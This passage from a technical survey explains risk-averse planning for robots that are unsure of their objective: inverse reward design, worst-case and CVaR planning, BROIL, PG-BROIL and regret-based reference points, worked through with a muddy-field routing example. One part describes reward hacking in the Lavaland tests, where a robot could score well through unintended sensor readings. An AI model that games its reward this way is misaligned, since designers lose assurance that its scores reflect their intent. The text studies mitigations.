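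Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves one cell at a time towards a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They counted how many runs entered a lava cell, both for the cautious robot with each approximation and for a robot that took the written reward literally.

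The simplest test concerned side effects, meaning harm caused by something the designer left out. The robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but nothing in training showed what reward lava should carry. The literal robot might drive over lava if that was quickest. The cautious robot went round it because some of its candidate objectives penalised lava heavily.

Another test concerned reward hacking, in which a robot scores well in a way the designer did not intend. The robot had two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target, and the sensors always agreed in training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Rewarding either sensor's indicators would have led to the same driving in training, so the robot's posterior included reward functions based on each. The worst of these gave no reward for the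 lava cells, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

The hardest tests removed the terrain indicators, so the robot had no lava detector. Instead, it received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, a linear regression trained on 1,000 examples of these three terrains predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the reward depended on the label.

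The cautious robot avoided lava more reliably than the literal one. With raw numbers, the results were essentially the same as with indicators. With classifier labels, every method did much worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a classifier with no category for lava has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target, which attracts the literal robot. The cautious robot has trouble because it makes its inferences from the classifier's labels. It has to find linear weights that reproduce the training behaviour and work out how uncertain those weights are, and the labelling makes it hard to find the weights.

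These results support the combination of inverse reward design and worst-case planning, but they don't show how much each contributed. The comparison robot ignored its uncertainty, and no robot in the main experiment planned for the mean of the same posterior. The score also counted only lava, so a robot would have lost nothing by taking very long detours. Since the only unfamiliar terrain was harmful, caution was very unlikely to be a mistake. No human designer took part, and for the tests with indicators, the experimenters picked the written rewards at random.

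The more recent *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also focuses on the worst case. It treats reward hacking as a contest with the worst reward in a set, and reports better worst-case performance and more stable behaviour than earlier methods across several environments. Since the method is designed to improve the worst case, how much performance it loses in ordinary cases is more informative.

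### One worst case for the route, or one for each step

"The worst objective" can mean two things for a route with several kinds of terrain. The planner can look for the single candidate under which the whole route costs most:

whole-route cost = maxₖ Σ (cost of each step under candidate *k*)

Or it can look for the worst candidate afresh at every step:

per-step cost = Σ maxₖ (cost of that step under candidate *k*)

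Suppose a route has 10 metres of mud and 10 metres of grass. One candidate objective assigns a penalty of 10 per metre to mud and 1 to grass, and the other reverses these values. The whole route has a penalty of 110 under either candidate. The per-step method takes the mud penalty from the first candidate and the grass penalty from the second, so its total is 200. If the alternative is 150 metres of road with a penalty of 1 per metre, the per-step method selects the road, even though the first route has a lower penalty under both candidates.

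Neither candidate gives a cost of 200. The per-step method in effect plans for a person who hates both mud and grass, although the evidence indicates that she hates only one. Its practical advantage is that each cell gets its own highest cost, so the robot has an ordinary costmap again and can use a fast search, which the whole-route rule doesn't allow.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the per-step and whole-route versions in a pilot, and the per-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect that this came from storing the posterior as samples. The whole-route version can show how bad a route could be only if a single sample heavily penalizes every dangerous terrain. The per-step version can use a different sample for each terrain. Suppose there are two unfamiliar terrains and each sample has a 20% chance of heavily penalizing either one, independently of the other. With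 ten samples, the chance that each terrain is heavily penalized in at least one sample is about 80%, but the chance that some sample heavily penalizes both is only about 34%. If their explanation is right, the per-step version compensated for a crude approximation of the posterior, and its advantage might shrink with better sampling.

The opposite danger appears in work on larger problems. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, warn that choosing the worst reward separately for each state can make a self-driving car so conservative that it fails to approach its destination. They also prove that if a planner runs the usual step-by-step calculation on a set of linked rewards, it gets the answer for a bigger set, the smallest one that contains the original and lets the reward in each state vary independently. In the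 example above, the bigger set includes the person who assigns a penalty of 10 to both mud and grass.

Their alternative lets the rewards differ from a best guess in any state, but limits the overall size of the differences (in one version, the square root of the sum of their squares) to α. If a route enters 100 cells once each and later steps aren't discounted, the worst such change lowers its total reward by 10α. If each cell could separately be worse by α, the route would lose 100α. In their simulations, planning with the shared limit was less conservative than planning with a separate limit for each state. The per-step rule therefore looks better suited to a short trip with a rough posterior than to a long trip, where small doubts about many cells add up.

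### Learning from a driver as a game

The whole-route rule is older than inverse reward design. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used it for a robot that learns from an expert's demonstrations. Earlier methods matched the expert's average features, which guarantees that the robot does about as well as the expert but also about as badly. Syed and Schapire set up a game instead. The robot chooses how to drive, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make the robot look worst in comparison with the expert:

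*v* = max over ways of driving, min over weights [ robot's reward − expert's reward ]

The robot can always guarantee a score of at least zero, which means doing at least as well as the expert. By a theorem of John von Neumann's, the value of the game is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and the robot can then match or beat the expert by driving in the best way for those weights. The robot can do better than zero when it knows which features are good and which are bad. If it drives faster than the expert and has fewer collisions, it beats the expert whatever the weights are.

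Their algorithm solves the game in rounds. In each round, the robot finds the best way of driving for the current weights, and the algorithm then raises the weight of every feature on which the robot did poorly compared with the expert and lowers the others. Syed and Schapire tested it on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and went off the road on purpose, with 2.23 collisions a second. An older method copied this expert exactly. The game-playing robot drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It drove the same way when there was no expert and the opponent picked the weights that made the robot's own reward lowest.

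That improvement over the expert came from knowing that collisions are bad. If the designer isn't sure of a feature's sign and includes the feature with both signs, the value of the game falls to zero and the robot goes back to imitating the expert. A worst-case planner can beat the expert only if the candidate set excludes reward functions that favor collisions.

The solution is a mixture of ways of driving, and the robot picks one at random before it sets off. Mixing can help against an opponent. Suppose the robot can take 20 metres of mud, 20 metres of grass or 150 metres of road, with the same two candidates as before. Each short route has a cost of 200 under one candidate and 20 under the other, so a robot that must pick a single route takes the road. If it tosses a coin between mud and grass, its average cost is 110 under both candidates, but an operator who hates mud still gets a cost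 of 200 on half the trips. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also points out that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to the system's users.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solved the game with a single linear program. Its variables are how often the robot is expected to take each action in each cell. Linear constraints ensure that these values match a policy the robot could follow, and the program maximises the robot's smallest advantage over the expert. The result is a single policy, so the robot doesn't need to pick one at random at the start, though the policy may still randomise between actions in a cell. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, the method took 11 seconds to get within 5% of the expert's value, compared with 1,128 seconds for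 the fastest version of the older algorithm.

The linear program is faster than the older algorithm and has the same worst-case guarantee, but it did worse when the expert was poor. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used an expert who avoided collisions but was mediocre at everything else, then scored the robots with randomly chosen weights. The expert averaged 6.32, the linear program 7.26 and the older algorithm 8.76. They suggest that the linear program fails to break ties well when several policies beat the expert.

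Ties are a general weakness of the worst-case rule. Suppose the field had a fourth route with 126 metres of road and 2 metres of mud. At *w* = 12 it has a cost of 150, the same as the long route, so the rule ranks them equally. But the fourth route has a lower cost under both of the other candidates, at 127 and 130. A sensible planner would break such ties by average cost.

### A robot arm that plans after corrections

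In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley applied the rule to a simulated robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop and across a table. A person corrects the arm's path, for example by pushing it away from the laptop. If the table is next to the laptop, the push also moves the arm away from the table, and a robot that keeps only a best estimate may conclude that the person wants it to avoid both. Their robot uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity. After each correction, it compares the features of the corrected path with those of its own path and adjusts its estimate of the weights, making larger changes where it is less certain. It also updates its uncertainty about each weight.

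When the corrections stop, the robot builds 2*k* + 1 candidate sets of weights for *k* features. These are its estimate and the points one standard deviation away from it in each direction. With two features, the laptop and the table, there are five candidates. A risk-averse robot chooses the path whose lowest reward across the candidates is highest. A risk-seeking robot chooses the path with the highest reward under any one candidate, and a risk-neutral robot uses only the estimate.

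This construction bounds the candidate set, but the designer still has to choose the bound. The field posterior has a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of about 3.4, so one standard deviation above the mean is about 5.5. At that weight, the robot takes the middle route, which has a cost of 145. At two standard deviations, about 8.8, it takes the long route. One standard deviation may be a sensible limit when the uncertainty follows a bell curve, but in the field it would exclude the operator who loathes mud, who is the reason for caution.

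Solving the problem exactly was too hard for an arm with many joints, so Losey and O'Malley reversed the order of the calculation. The robot finds the best path for each candidate, picks the candidate whose best path has the highest cost, and plans for that candidate. In the field example this gives the right answer, because *w* = 12 has the highest-cost best route, which is the long one. But with the choice of mud, grass or road, each candidate has a best route that costs 20. The robot plans for one candidate and takes a route that costs 200 under the other, though the road would have kept the cost to 150. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't justify the shortcut, since it requires that both sides be able to mix their choices.

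The evidence for this kind of planning is thin. Losey and O'Malley illustrated the cautious paths in simulation but did not measure whether those paths suited the simulated person better. Their comparisons of error and regret measured only how fast the robot learned.

### Unfamiliar terrain that would have been good

A worst-case planner also avoids unfamiliar things that the person would have liked. Suppose someone lays a 60-metre paved track across the field, and the robot has never seen paving. If its candidate objectives give paving a penalty of anywhere from 0.5 to 12 per metre, the track's total penalty could be as low as 30 or as high as 720. The long way round has a penalty of 150, which is lower than the track's worst case, so the robot keeps taking it. Because the robot never drives on the track, the operator can't react to it driving there, and the robot's candidate objectives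 stay the same.

One argument for guarding against the worst case is that crossing dangerous ground can do much more harm than avoiding safe ground. Lava destroys the robot, while a missed shortcut wastes a few minutes. This is a good reason for caution where the worst outcome is permanent and a safe detour adds little time. It is a weaker reason in the muddy field, where the worst outcome is an annoyed operator and the detour adds time to every trip.

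Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the objection themselves, noting that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. They propose that the robot use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer, and they expect such questions to be key to dealing with badly specified rewards. For the paved track, a single question would be enough. Worst-case planning is therefore a way to behave until someone answers, and a robot with nobody to ask will keep avoiding the track.

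## The case for weighing the average against the worst tail

A worst-case planner can send the robot on a long detour because of a candidate objective with a probability of one in a million, while a planner that uses the mean can choose a route despite a one-in-ten chance that the operator will hate it. A compromise is to evaluate each route on a chosen share of the worst cases, weighting each candidate there by its probability. Finance has long used measures of this kind, and Brown and colleagues applied one to robots that infer their objectives from people.

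### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The cost *C* of a route depends on which candidate is true, so the robot has a probability for each possible value of *C*. For a tail fraction *q*, the value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that *C* exceeds with probability *q* or less. With *q* = 20%, the middle route across the muddy field has a VaR of 110, because its cost exceeds 110 only if *w* = 12, which has probability 0.1. The short route has a VaR of 120 and the long route 150.

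VaR doesn't depend on how high costs go beyond the threshold. If the harshest candidate were *w* = 1,200 instead of 12, the short route's cost under it would rise from 520 to 48,040, but its VaR would stay at 120. VaR can also jump when the designer changes the tail fraction only slightly. The short route's VaR is 520 for a tail of 9% and 120 for 11%.

VaR is also hard to optimise. Brown and colleagues note that finding the policy with the best VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The planner has to choose which candidates to ignore. With 2,000 equally likely candidates and a 5% tail, it may ignore any 100, and each choice can lead to a different best route.

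Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the costs in the tail instead of reading off the cost at its edge. For the middle route and a 20% tail, *w* = 12 fills half of the tail and *w* = 2 fills the other half, so the CVaR is (210 + 110) ÷ 2 = 160. A general formula, which Brown and colleagues take from the finance literature, covers cases like this one, where only part of a candidate's probability falls in the tail. Written for costs, it is:

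CVaR = min over *s* of [ *s* + E[max(*C* − *s*, 0)] ÷ *q* ]

Here *s* is a trial threshold, and E[…] is the average amount by which the cost exceeds it. Raising *s* by 1 adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by the probability of exceeding *s*, divided by *q*. The two effects balance when that probability equals *q*, so the best threshold is the VaR. For the middle route and a 20% tail, *s* = 95 gives 175, *s* = 110 gives 160 and *s* = 210 gives 210. The lowest is 160, as before.

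The formula also removes the difficulty with VaR. The planner can adjust *s* and the route together, and because the expression is convex, the solver won't stop at a solution that is only locally best.

### Where the choice of route switches

In the muddy field, the size of the tail decides between the middle route and the long one:

| Route | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 40% | CVaR, worst 25% | CVaR, worst 10% |
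|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 124 | 220 | 280 | 520 |
| Middle | 111 | 135 | 150 | 210 |
| Long | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The long route has the lowest CVaR for tail fractions under 25%, and the middle route has the lowest above that. CVaR equals the expected cost when the tail is 100% and, in this example, the worst-case cost when the tail is 10% or less, so the two earlier rules are special cases of minimizing CVaR.

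A planner that minimises only CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. With a 10% tail, it would prefer the long route even if that route were 209 metres long. The operator's expected cost would then be 98 higher than on the middle route, in exchange for saving 1 in the worst tenth of cases. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their remedy is to score each route by a weighted sum:

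score = λ × expected cost + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The risk level λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the robot plans for the mean objective, and at λ = 0 it plans only for the tail. With a 10% tail, the middle route scores 210 − 99λ and the long route scores 150 at every λ, so the robot switches from the long route to the middle one when λ rises above 60 ÷ 99, or about 0.61.

Every muddy route has a higher cost under a more mud-averse candidate, so in this field CVaR effectively raises the average weight of mud. Averaging over the worst 25% raises it from the mean of 2.1 to 6, and so does the mixture with λ = 0.61 and a 10% tail. Both settings are switch points because the middle and long routes have equal cost at *w* = 6.

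Unlike the worst case, CVaR depends on how probable the harsh candidate is. Suppose the robot gives *w* = 12 a probability of 1% and splits the remaining 99% between the other two candidates in the same proportions as before. The middle route's CVaR for a 10% tail is then 120, and the robot takes that route even at λ = 0. It switches to the long route when the probability of *w* = 12 reaches 4%. A designer who trusts the posterior will see this as an advantage over the worst-case rule. But if the posterior gives 1% to a candidate that should have 10%, the robot loses its protection against that candidate.

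### How BROIL finds a route

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), starts with candidate objectives sampled from the posterior, each with a probability *p*ᵢ. If the robot draws 2,000 samples, each gets a probability of 1/2,000.

Like the linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire, the program then solves for visit frequencies, written *u*(cell, action), which are how often the robot expects to take each action in each cell. The cost under candidate *i* is a weighted sum of these frequencies:

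*C*ᵢ = Σ (cost of the action in the cell under candidate *i*) × *u*(cell, action)

The frequencies also have to describe a trip that the robot could make. For each cell, this requires:

departures = probability of starting there + γ × arrivals

The discount factor γ, such as 0.95, makes later visits count less. The program uses visit frequencies instead of whole routes because both expressions are linear in the frequencies.

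The maximum in the CVaR formula is not linear, but a standard trick gets round this. The program adds a variable *z*ᵢ for each candidate, requires it to be at least 0 and at least *C*ᵢ − *s*, and then minimises

λ Σ *p*ᵢ*C*ᵢ + (1 − λ) [ *s* + (Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ) ÷ *q* ]

A larger *z*ᵢ makes the total worse, so the solver sets each one to its lowest allowed value, max(*C*ᵢ − *s*, 0), which is the excess in the CVaR formula. The problem is now a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

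To turn the solution into behaviour, the robot divides each frequency by the total for its cell:

probability of the action in the cell = *u*(cell, action) ÷ (sum of *u* over all actions in the cell)

If two actions in a cell have positive frequencies, the robot picks between them at random. BROIL averages over these random choices before it computes the tail, so choosing randomly between mud and grass counts as a hedge, as it does in Syed and Schapire's game.

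Brown and colleagues report that the program handles thousands of cells in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Getting the posterior is harder, because Bayesian IRL typically has to solve a planning problem for every set of weights it considers.

### A factory and a small grid

The first test of BROIL uses a prior and no demonstrations. A factory's machines age through four stages, and at each stage the planner can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement follows a bell curve. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a small chance of being very high, and this chance grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 cost functions from this prior and defined the tail as the worst 1%.

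At λ = 1, the planner never replaced anything, because doing nothing cost less on average. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the last stage and did so with some probability in the second and third. Intermediate settings gave up a small amount of expected return for a large improvement in CVaR. The program treats the costs as an unknown objective, but the uncertainty in this example is mostly about how much damage an old machine will do. A factory owner could be unsure about the damage even if she knew exactly what she wanted, so the test shows that the mathematics works but shows little about planning when people's wishes are uncertain.

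The second test is closer to a robot learning from a person. A grid has red and white cells, whose costs are unknown, and an exit in the bottom right corner. The only demonstration stays on white cells and suggests that the demonstrator prefers white to red and wants to leave. It contains no moves from the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and defined the tail as the worst 5%.

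Brown and colleagues tried two versions of BROIL. The absolute version scores the robot's own cost. The demonstrator-relative version subtracts the demonstration's cost under the same candidate, so it measures how much worse the robot does than the person it learned from. They call this difference baseline regret. The regret defined earlier instead compares a route with the best one for each candidate.

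At λ = 0, the absolute version took a shortcut through a red cell, while the demonstrator-relative version avoided red altogether and took shortcuts only as λ rose. A smaller case shows why the two can disagree. Suppose the demonstration crosses 8 white cells. From its own starting point, the robot can cross 8 white cells or take a shortcut with 3 white cells and 1 red. One candidate gives white a cost of 5 and red a cost of 6, and another gives them costs of 1 and 8:

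| Robot's route | Cost if white 5, red 6 | Cost if white 1, red 8 | Worst cost | Worst cost relative to the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 white | 40 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 white, 1 red | 21 | 11 | 21 | 3 |

If the robot judges a route by its absolute reward, the danger is that all cells carry a high penalty, so it prefers a short trip. If it judges the route relative to the demonstration, a high penalty on white cells does no harm, because the demonstrator incurred it too. The remaining danger is that red is worse than white, so the robot keeps to white. The relative version therefore carries over more of the demonstrator's habits to places she never visited. That helps if she avoided red because she dislikes it, but it could also preserve a habit that had nothing to do with her preferences.

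### What the comparison can show

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL on the grid with maximum entropy IRL and with Syed, Bowling and Schapire's worst-case linear program. Both alternatives produced highly random behaviour. Maximum entropy IRL sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. The worst-case method avoided red but didn't always leave quickly. BROIL had a better expected return and a better CVaR than either.

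The worst-case method was at a disadvantage because Brown and colleagues let each weight be positive or negative. Unless the bad features are specified in advance, the method can only minimise the largest difference between its feature counts and the demonstrator's, which amounts to imitating her. Maximum entropy IRL is also an odd baseline, because its random policy models how the demonstrator drives, and a robot could instead use the same weights to plan a single best path. BROIL with λ = 1 is the closest comparison for the effect of caution, because it plans for the mean of the same posterior.

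Brown and colleagues scored every method on samples from the posterior that BROIL had optimised over, not against a true objective. No other policy can beat BROIL on those samples when the score is the mixture of expected return and CVaR that BROIL maximises, so its win on that score was guaranteed and only the margin was uncertain. The test can show how much expected return has to be given up for a given amount of protection if the posterior is right, but not whether the demonstrator would have preferred the cautious path.

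The published reviews of the paper by Brown and colleagues disagree about how much this matters. One reviewer liked the absence of a single "true" objective because it kept the analysis fair, but thought the central problem was a prior that doesn't match reality. Another asked for evidence of what happens when the reward distribution is wrong. The paper doesn't test this, but the muddy field example suggests that it matters, since changing one candidate's probability from 1% to 10% changes the route.

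Another reviewer asked how errors in the sampling affect the result. With 2,000 samples and a 1% tail, 20 samples determine the CVaR of a route. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, quote a general bound for an estimate from *n* independent samples. With 95% confidence, the estimate understates the true CVaR by no more than

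(highest possible cost − lowest possible cost) × √(5 ln 60 ÷ (*qn*))

For 2,000 samples and a 5% tail, the bound on the error is 45% of the whole range of costs. For a 1% tail, it is slightly more than the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Actual errors are usually much smaller, and newer bounds are tighter. But a planner tends to pick a route that looks good partly by luck in its samples, and the bound doesn't account for this.

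The reviews don't mention that a person's weights have no fixed scale, which is a problem for CVaR as well as the mean. Brown and colleagues rescale every candidate so that the squares of its weights add up to 1. In the muddy field, this would give the candidate *w* = 12 a road weight of only 0.08 and *w* = 0.5 a road weight of 0.89. The CVaR for a 10% tail would become 54 for the short route, 85 for the middle and 134 for the long. The expected costs would rank the routes in the same order, so the robot would drive through the mud at every risk level, even if a designer turned λ down to protect an operator who hates mud.

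### From a grid to continuous control

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of cells and a model of where each action leads. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to robots that move continuously and have to learn by trial how they respond to commands. The extended method, PG-BROIL, keeps the mixture of expected return and CVaR but improves a policy gradually instead of solving for the best one at once.

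In each round, the robot runs its current policy and records what happens. It then scores the same recordings under every candidate objective, which takes more computation but no more driving. From these scores, the method finds the threshold *s* by trying each candidate's average cost in the CVaR formula. Finally, it adjusts the policy to lower a weighted sum of the costs. A candidate outside the tail has weight λ*p*ᵢ, and a candidate in the tail has weight

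*p*ᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ) ÷ *q*)

Suppose the robot in the muddy field currently takes the short route, with λ = 0.5 and a 10% tail that contains only *w* = 12. The weights are 0.3 for *w* = 0.5, 0.15 for *w* = 2 and 0.55 for *w* = 12. The weighted average of *w* is 7.05, which is above 6, so these weights favour the long route. For each unit of probability, a candidate in the tail counts eleven times as much as one outside it. A reviewer of the original paper wasn't convinced that CVaR is the best way to adjust for risk. One reason for doubt is this sharp step at the edge of the tail, because an operator's interests seem unlikely to change elevenfold at the tenth percentile.

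In one of Javed and colleagues' tests that started from a prior, a simulated robot moved towards a goal past gray patches, which could represent grass that hides mud or holes. Crossing gray was worth 5 on average, with a 70% chance of a bonus of 40 or 50 and a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. With a high λ, the robot went straight through the gray. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the gray, and at low values it took a longer path to avoid almost all of it.

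The policy trained at λ = 0 had a worse expected return and a worse CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2, even though CVaR was the only thing it was trained to improve. Javed and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable because candidates move in and out of the tail as the policy changes. They tried a smoother measure of risk and got similar results.

In other tests, the robot learned its posterior from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot in a white area surrounded by a gray border had to collect trash. One of the researchers supplied the demonstrations, and three comparisons between them indicated that trash was good and gray was bad but left the value of simply being on white unclear. In another test, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered.

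| Method | TrashBot: trash collected | TrashBot: steps on gray | Arm: steps in the unknown region | Arm: steps at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely objective | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean objective | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Guarding against bad outcomes only | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The TrashBot result is surprising because caution made the robot more productive. Under the mean objective, standing on white was worth about as much as picking up trash, so the robot had little reason to look for any. Many other candidate objectives gave white a negative weight, so a robot that had to do tolerably under those as well could not just stand still. The method that guards only against bad outcomes also uses CVaR, but applies it to uncertainty in how the robot's movements turn out under a single learned objective. That method collected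 the least trash, which supports treating the two kinds of risk separately.

In the arm experiment, the unknown region could have had any weight from −1 to +1, and both the mean and the most likely objective happened to make it positive. Robots that planned for either objective therefore entered the region, while PG-BROIL mostly stayed out. PG-BROIL's small lead at the target means little, because results varied by more than 60 steps between trials and Javed and colleagues trained each method only three times.

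In a simulated boxing game, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it took, while the five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. Javed and colleagues reported results at λ = 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for boxing. For TrashBot and boxing, they say they picked the value that did best. A robot in the field has to set λ before it knows the outcome, so these results probably overstate how well it would do. Still, PG-BROIL's behaviour came much closer to the researchers' intended goal than behaviour from the mean objective did, which the tests of BROIL on its own posterior could not show.

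### Scoring each cell or the whole route

Neither program gives a robot a costmap, and optimizing the CVaR of a whole route rules out a fast path search, just as optimizing its worst case does. A designer who wants to keep the fast search can compute a CVaR for each cell and add them up along the route, which gives an upper bound on the route's CVaR.

To see why, take two cells with uncertain costs *A* and *B*, and let *a* and *b* be the thresholds that minimise the CVaR formula for each. Under any candidate, the amount by which *A* + *B* exceeds *a* + *b* is no more than the two separate excesses added together:

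max(*A* + *B* − *a* − *b*, 0) ≤ max(*A* − *a*, 0) + max(*B* − *b*, 0)

Putting the threshold *a* + *b* into the formula for the pair therefore gives at most the sum of the separate CVaRs. The best threshold for the pair can only lower the result, so

CVaR(*A* + *B*) ≤ CVaR(*A*) + CVaR(*B*)

Adding the remaining cells one at a time extends the result to the whole route. Pariente and Indelman list this property, called subadditivity, among the requirements for a coherent risk measure.

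Suppose a route crosses 10 metres of mud and 10 metres of grass. With probability 0.1, the operator hates mud, and each metre of it costs 10. With probability 0.1, she hates grass instead, and each metre of grass costs 10. Every other metre costs 1. For a 15% tail, the mud and the grass each have a CVaR of 70, for a total of 140. The whole route has a CVaR of only 110, because she never hates both terrains. A planner that adds up the CVaRs of individual cells would take a 130-metre road instead, even though the road's CVaR is 130.

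VaR has no such guarantee. With the same tail, the mud and the grass each have a VaR of 10, for a sum of 20, but the whole route has a VaR of 110. Each dislike is too unlikely to reach the threshold alone, but the probability of at least one is 20%. A costmap built from VaR could therefore lead the robot to take several small risks that add up to a large one.

In the muddy field, the sum of the cells' CVaRs equals the CVaR of the route. Mud is the only terrain whose weight is uncertain, so the same candidates form the tail in every muddy cell. For a 10% tail, a robot there can use a penalty of 12 per metre of mud and plan with its ordinary search.

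### CVaR when the robot can't see everything

The choice between cells and whole routes also arises for robots that can't fully observe their situation, such as a robot that isn't sure where it is. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) compares applying CVaR to the total cost of the trip, to the value of the robot's next belief at every stage, and to the cost of each step over the states the robot might be in.

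Applying CVaR to the total cost captures the risk of a bad trip but makes step-by-step planning intractable. Applying it at every stage compounds the error, and the bound on that error can grow tenfold with each further step when the tail is 10%. Pariente and Indelman favour applying it only to each step's own cost, then minimising the expected total with existing software. The factor of ten then enters the error bound only once. Their other paper applies CVaR to the total and speeds up the calculation with a simpler model of the world, which lets the planner discard actions that are provably worse.

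In both papers, the robot's state is hidden but the cost rule is known. A designer could formally treat the operator's weight for mud as part of the hidden state, but the two methods would then behave very differently. The method that applies CVaR to the total first averages each step's cost over the hidden states. If the robot learns nothing new about the operator on the way, this averaging removes all the uncertainty about her, and the robot takes the middle route however small the tail. The method that applies CVaR to each step becomes the per-cell sum, and the robot takes the long route for a 10% tail. A planner labelled "risk-averse" may therefore offer no protection against a wrong guess about what the operator wants.

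### Learning from unevenly compared routes

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) starts with uncertainty about the objective and later tests protection against bad outcomes. The robot learns from a fixed set of comparisons in which people say which of two recorded trips they prefer. Some trips appear in many comparisons and others in few, but the usual method fits one reward function and doesn't record how much evidence supports each score.

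Xu and colleagues treat each comparison as a vote. They use a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as votes accumulate, to describe the chance that a trip beats an average one. If the votes alone set the curve, 3 wins in 4 comparisons and 30 wins in 40 would both give an average of 0.75, but the standard deviation would be about 0.19 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. The method then trains a network to predict a range of possible rewards for each step and chooses actions by the CVaR of the total reward.

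The tests add random disturbances to the robot's movement in certain regions. Trips through these regions then vary more, so each particular trip appears in fewer comparisons. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, the method spent an average of 22 steps in the disturbed region, compared with 58 for standard preference learning. Its average reward was slightly lower (−1,896 against −1,815), but its average over the worst 10 of 100 trials was much higher (−2,215 against −3,092). The worst trials averaged −2,635 without CVaR and −2,577 without the vote-based curve, so both parts of the method contributed.

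These scores measure how badly trips turned out under one fixed reward, with no variation in what the person wants. They are therefore evidence about outcome risk, even though the method's uncertainty comes from a shortage of human judgments. The experiment was also designed so that the dangerous regions were the rarely compared ones. On a real site, people may rarely compare trips along a new paved track just because it opened last week, and this method would give the robot a reason to avoid it.

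## The case for judging routes by regret, and for asking

Worst-case and CVaR planners compare how bad a route is under one candidate objective with how bad it is under another. But a person's driving doesn't give the robot a common unit or a common zero for that comparison. Her choices can show that she prefers 10 metres of mud to 15 extra metres of road, but not whether either drive is good or bad for her in itself. Regret doesn't need a common zero, because it compares each route only with other routes under the same candidate. The robot can also use regret to decide when a question is worth asking.

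### How the choice of zero can decide the route

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met this problem when they planned for the worst case. Suppose the designer of the field robot measures every route against the short one, so that the middle route counts as 50 more metres of road and 30 fewer metres of mud. This subtracts the same amounts from every route. Each candidate still ranks the routes as before, and a robot that plans for the mean objective still takes the middle route. But the highest costs change, and so does the worst-case choice:

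| Route that counts as zero | Highest cost of short | Highest cost of middle | Highest cost of long | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 210 | 150 | Long |
| Short | 0 | 35 | 90 | Short |
| Middle | 310 | 0 | 55 | Middle |
| Long | 370 | 60 | 0 | Long |

The worst-case planner takes whichever route the designer used as zero, unless another route is better under every candidate. The zero route costs 0 under every candidate, so another route has a lower worst-case cost only if it costs less than 0 under all of them. CVaR with a 10% tail makes the same choices, because each candidate in the field has a probability of at least 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this dependence on the zero point clearly undesirable, since a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary.

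Their remedy is to score each route against a reference point. They tried three:

- **The initial state.** The robot's starting point gets the value zero under every candidate. A robot that is very unsure about everything else then tends to stay where it is.
- **The training drives.** The average features of the drives that the written reward produced in training count as zero, so an unsure robot tries to repeat those drives. BROIL's demonstrator-relative version uses a demonstration in a similar way.
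- **The other available routes.** The robot compares each route with everything else it could do under the same candidate.

Written for costs, the score for the last of these is:

score = cost of the route + ln Σ exp(−cost of each available route)

Under the maximum entropy model, this score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a person with those weights would take the route. The lowest-cost route dominates the sum, so the second term is close to minus that route's cost. The score is therefore close to the route's regret, which is its cost minus the lowest cost. With three routes, the score exceeds the regret by at most ln 3, or about 1.1.

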